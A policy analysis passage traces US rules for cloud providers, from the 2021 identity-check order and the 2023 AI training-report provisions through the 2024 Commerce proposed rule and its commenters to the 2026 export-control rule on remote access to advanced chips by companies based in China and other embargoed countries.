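A report would not by itself stop a training run. Commerce needed evidence of hacking to impose special measures. It also proposed that, after assessing a provider's compliance, it could review transactions under a separate power over information technology and block those that posed too great a risk. But Trump created that power in 2019 to deal with technology from foreign adversaries, and it is unclear how well it would apply to a foreign customer renting American computers.

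### An exemption that does not cover AI

The 2021 order allowed exemptions for companies with good security practices, and in the 2024 rule Commerce proposed how to get one. A provider would set up a program to detect and respond to warning signs of abuse, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with police and shared data with other providers. If Commerce approved, the provider would no longer need a Customer Identification Program. Microsoft, Google and others had argued in 2021 for monitoring behavior instead of checking identities, and Commerce largely accepted that idea in the proposed exemption.

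The exemption covers the whole regulation except the sections on AI training reports and enforcement. An exempt provider could stop verifying thousands of small customers, but it would still have to know who its largest foreign AI customers were and report their training runs, with each customer's name, address and payment details. This is probably because both orders allow exemptions from identity checks, but section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order does not mention any from AI reporting.

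Commerce estimated that the proposed rule would cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, annualized. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate assumes 25 providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though Commerce thought the rule would probably not affect most of them. Commerce expected an AI training report to take 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic if the provider has to ask its customer about four years of security incidents.

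Commerce did not quantify the benefits, saying it lacked the data. It argued that cyberattacks are costly, which is true but does not show how many the rule would prevent.

### How Commerce explained the connection

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the threats, ending with foreign hackers who train AI models on rented computers. The next paragraph begins, "To address these threats, the President issued E.O. 13984", but that order, from 2021, does not mention AI. In the cost analysis, Commerce likewise quoted Biden's concerns about AI, including bias and lost jobs, and then presented the 2021 order as a response to them.

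This may just be careless drafting, but it suits the legal argument because it makes AI training look like part of the cyber emergency from the start. The regulation's formal list of legal authorities also includes the 2021 order but leaves out the 2023 one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), more accurately describes the 2023 order as one that "builds on" the 2021 order.

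The table compares the 2021 order with the cloud provisions of the 2023 order. It omits the developers' duties under section 4.2(a), which are based on the Defense Production Act.

| | 2021 order | 2023 order, 4.2(c) and (d) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated threat** | Foreign hackers who rent American servers | The same hackers, and AI models that could help them |
| **Trigger** | A foreign person opens or keeps a cloud account of any size | A foreign person trains a reportable model, or has an account with a foreign reseller |
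| **Duty** | Providers verify identity and keep records; Commerce may restrict accounts | Providers report training runs to Commerce; foreign resellers verify identity |
| **Legal basis** | IEEPA and the 2015 cyber emergency | The same |
| **Reach** | American providers and their foreign customers, with sub-lessees | The same providers, and foreign resellers through them |

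## 2024 to 2026: new supporters, old critics and a change of legal tool

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and received 522 submissions, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Commerce's 2021 notice had drawn 21. Some commenters wanted Commerce to abandon the disclosure requirements, and others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and providers. Akin expected a final rule, though perhaps a narrower one.

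The policy's new supporters in 2023, Microsoft and the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, had endorsed checks on the largest AI customers but not the rest of what Commerce wanted to do.

### Who wanted what in 2024

In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, the think tank ITIF asked the Biden administration to scrap both parts of the proposed rule, the identity checks and the AI reports. Its case against identity checks had barely changed since 2021, and some of the text looks recycled. For example, ITIF still warned of delicate talks over a successor to Privacy Shield, although those talks had concluded the year before.

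ITIF did cite new evidence, including NSTAC's finding that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse and the case of Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and kept access to some American networks for at least five years. It also disputed officials' comparison with banks, which file reports on suspicious transactions. Banks can see what a transaction contains, but cloud companies generally can't see what their customers are doing. This is a good argument against having cloud companies file such reports, but it matters less for identity checks, which don't require a provider to look inside anyone's account.

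The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had asked for the order's repeal in 2021, softened its position slightly. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, asked the government to "revise or rescind" the order. As a fallback, Voci proposed that the Commerce Department limit the checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempt allies and close trading partners. Voci also wanted separate regulations for the two orders.

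The Chamber was more accommodating on AI reporting. It asked Commerce to limit the duty to very large training runs by customers in specific countries of concern. The provider would report how much computing the customer used and on what kind of infrastructure, but nothing about the customer's training methods or security.

| | Identity checks, 2021 | Identity checks, 2024 | AI reporting, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
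| **ITIF** | Scrap the order | Scrap them, or at least review whether they work | Scrap it |
| **U.S. Chamber of Commerce** | Repeal the order | Revise or rescind the order, or check only customers from countries of concern | Limit it to very large runs by customers from countries of concern |

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that had consulted industry, wanted to keep the regulation but reverse its priorities. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) takes no position on AI reporting. It calls identity checks a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers, who could recruit Americans as fronts or invent American identities. Commerce had proposed an exemption for companies with good programs against abuse. The institute wanted these programs to become the normal route, with identity checks as the fallback, and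 hoped that providers would run them jointly through a consortium that foreign companies might later join.

Both the institute and the Chamber thought the exemption was too uncertain to rely on. A company might spend heavily on monitoring and then have Commerce reject its application or later withdraw its approval, which would leave it without an identity program and in breach of the rule. They asked for minimum standards, a fair process before Commerce revoked an exemption, and no duty to build an identity program while an application was pending.

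### Testing the objections to AI reporting

Voci complained that Commerce's definitions of "large AI model" and "training" could cover many models that pose little risk. This was fair, since Commerce had proposed no threshold, but the remedy is to complete the definition. Voci suggested that providers report a foreign customer that used, for example, 10²⁶ operations within about three months on the most advanced export-controlled chips. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, would not count.

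The Chamber's test would cover some runs that the 2023 order's interim test did not. At 40% utilization, about 32,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, while the interim test required a single cluster of about 100,000. A provider would have to report the developer with 90,000 H100s in one building, and probably the one with 60,000 at each of two sites. A developer could still avoid being reported by using fewer chips for longer or, as ITIF warned, by staying just under the limit.

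Another objection was that providers don't know enough about their customers' work. A provider could learn some of the details Commerce wanted, such as a customer's past security incidents, only by asking. But Voci acknowledged that providers can normally see the amount of computing, the type of chip and the period of use. That is enough to notice a large training run, which is all that Egan and Heim's scheme required, but not always enough to tell training from other heavy use. A company that runs a popular chatbot could pass 10²⁶ operations over several years without training anything, which is why the Chamber wanted a time limit.

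ITIF and the Chamber also pointed out that the Stored Communications Act, part of a 1986 privacy law, bars cloud companies from giving the government customer records without legal process, the customer's consent or another exception. This objection is weak against identity checks, because the provider would keep the records, but serious against AI reports. A provider could require consent from customers renting a large cluster, but that would remind foreign customers of the government access that the critics expected to drive them away.

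Neither group estimated how many customers would leave, and the number is hard to predict. ITIF feared a repeat of the reaction to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American investigators use legal process to obtain data that American companies store abroad. France and other EU countries have cited that law to justify rules that disadvantage American providers. Identity checks could plausibly drive some customers away, since a bakery in Lyon can easily move its website to a French host. A developer who needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has fewer alternatives, and American export controls restrict some of them.

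### What became of the two orders

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, along with dozens of Biden's other directives. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under that order and to undo anything that conflicted with his own AI policy.

Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order, which appears to still be in force. In June 2025 he amended the 2015 sanctions order that the 2021 order depends on, limiting the sanctions to foreigners. This suggests that he wanted to keep the cyber emergency.

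The proposed rule thus lost the presidential order behind its AI reporting requirement, though the 2021 order still supports its identity checks. Commerce could in theory argue that the 2021 order also covers AI reporting, but the argument would be weak because that order does not mention sending reports to the government.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. It is less clear whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal (RIN 0694-AJ35 in the federal regulatory agenda) or left it pending. Either way, a proposed rule is not binding, so cloud companies still seem to have no duty under the 2021 order to verify their customers, nearly six years after Trump signed it.

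### The rented-chip gap in export controls

Commerce made more progress on the other aim that had emerged by 2023, denying computing power to China. It used export controls, which don't depend on the cyber emergency.

In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left companies unsure which older restrictions still applied. On 31 May 2026, the department clarified that advanced chips still required a license if they were going to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one outside China, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

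The same subsidiary could rent the chips without a license because Commerce still held its 2009 position on cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that Commerce had reaffirmed that position in 2014.

Commerce narrowed this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and effective on 19 November. It restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

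*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restriction as covering data centers in the embargoed countries. The restriction's text is broader, covering data centers "wherever located" depending on where the customer has its headquarters.

### When a supplier needs a license

The rule requires a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to one of these companies. It does not treat renting out computing as an export. Commerce will decide license applications case by case.

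"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The multiplication makes chips comparable when they work at different levels of precision. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s:

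12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

Renting that many chips would cost about $36,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. At 40% utilization, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The 2023 order's interim test was designed to identify the largest training runs, but the new threshold covers computing that an ordinary AI company might rent.

Suppose a data center in Norway orders H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Those chips total about 16,000,000 TPP, so a supplier who knows of the plan needs a license. If the Chinese company wants only 500, the supplier does not need one under this provision. If the data center later raises the number to 1,000, its owner or operator must get a license. Splitting the work between two sites with 500 chips each would not avoid the requirement if the sites are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance work as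 a single system.

Data centers that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Commerce appears to be relying on their need for more American chips, since the chips they use now have already arrived. Morrison Foerster also noted that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals.

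Commerce exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it thought they posed less of a threat. It also added a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files reports.

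### A different law and a different reason

The remote access rule belongs to the export control system, and Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 when it skipped the usual notice and comment period. The act does not require a president to declare an emergency. Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. It was in force three days after its release, while the 2021 order has produced only a proposal.

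The change of law also let Commerce state its reasons more directly, since it no longer had to present foreign AI training as a hacking problem. In the 2026 rule, Commerce says it wants to stop companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" under a recent executive order. It lists hacking as a danger alongside weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. It also mentions running models, which the 2023 order's threshold left out.

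Commerce still requires data centers and chip exporters to identify their customers through "robust due diligence", which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A data center has to trace a company's owners to find its ultimate parent, much as the 2024 proposed rule would have made providers identify anyone with a 25% stake. Commerce's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China had also made "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" a condition of some licenses, to prevent unauthorized remote access.

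These duties would do little to catch the hacker who rents a ten-dollar server in Virginia, because the server provides far too little computing power and is in the United States. The new control also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents 100,000 chips in Virginia, because delivering a chip there is not an export and Commerce describes the control as applying to "overseas data centers". The AI reporting duty in the 2024 proposed rule could have covered that company, though it would not have stopped it from training a model.

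### Reactions and Congress

The recorded support comes mainly from inside the administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This is unusual for an export control. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, for *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The wording of the press release may mean that the bureau had doubts, but the bureau did not explain it.

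Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia the week before. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that his departure heightened concerns that China could rent Nvidia's chips through data centers in Southeast Asia. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing but is unlikely to explain its content, since the rule is 132 pages long and lawyers had been expecting it for some time.

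Industry's position is not yet clear. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centers to be important issues for them. The Chamber's 2024 filing gives little indication of what it will say. It asked Commerce to concentrate on users from countries of concern that use advanced chips on a large scale, as the new rule does, but it was discussing reports to the government, not a license that Commerce can refuse.

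Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill does not appear to have become law. If enacted, it would let Commerce regulate the rental itself without having to show that someone had exported or transferred a chip.
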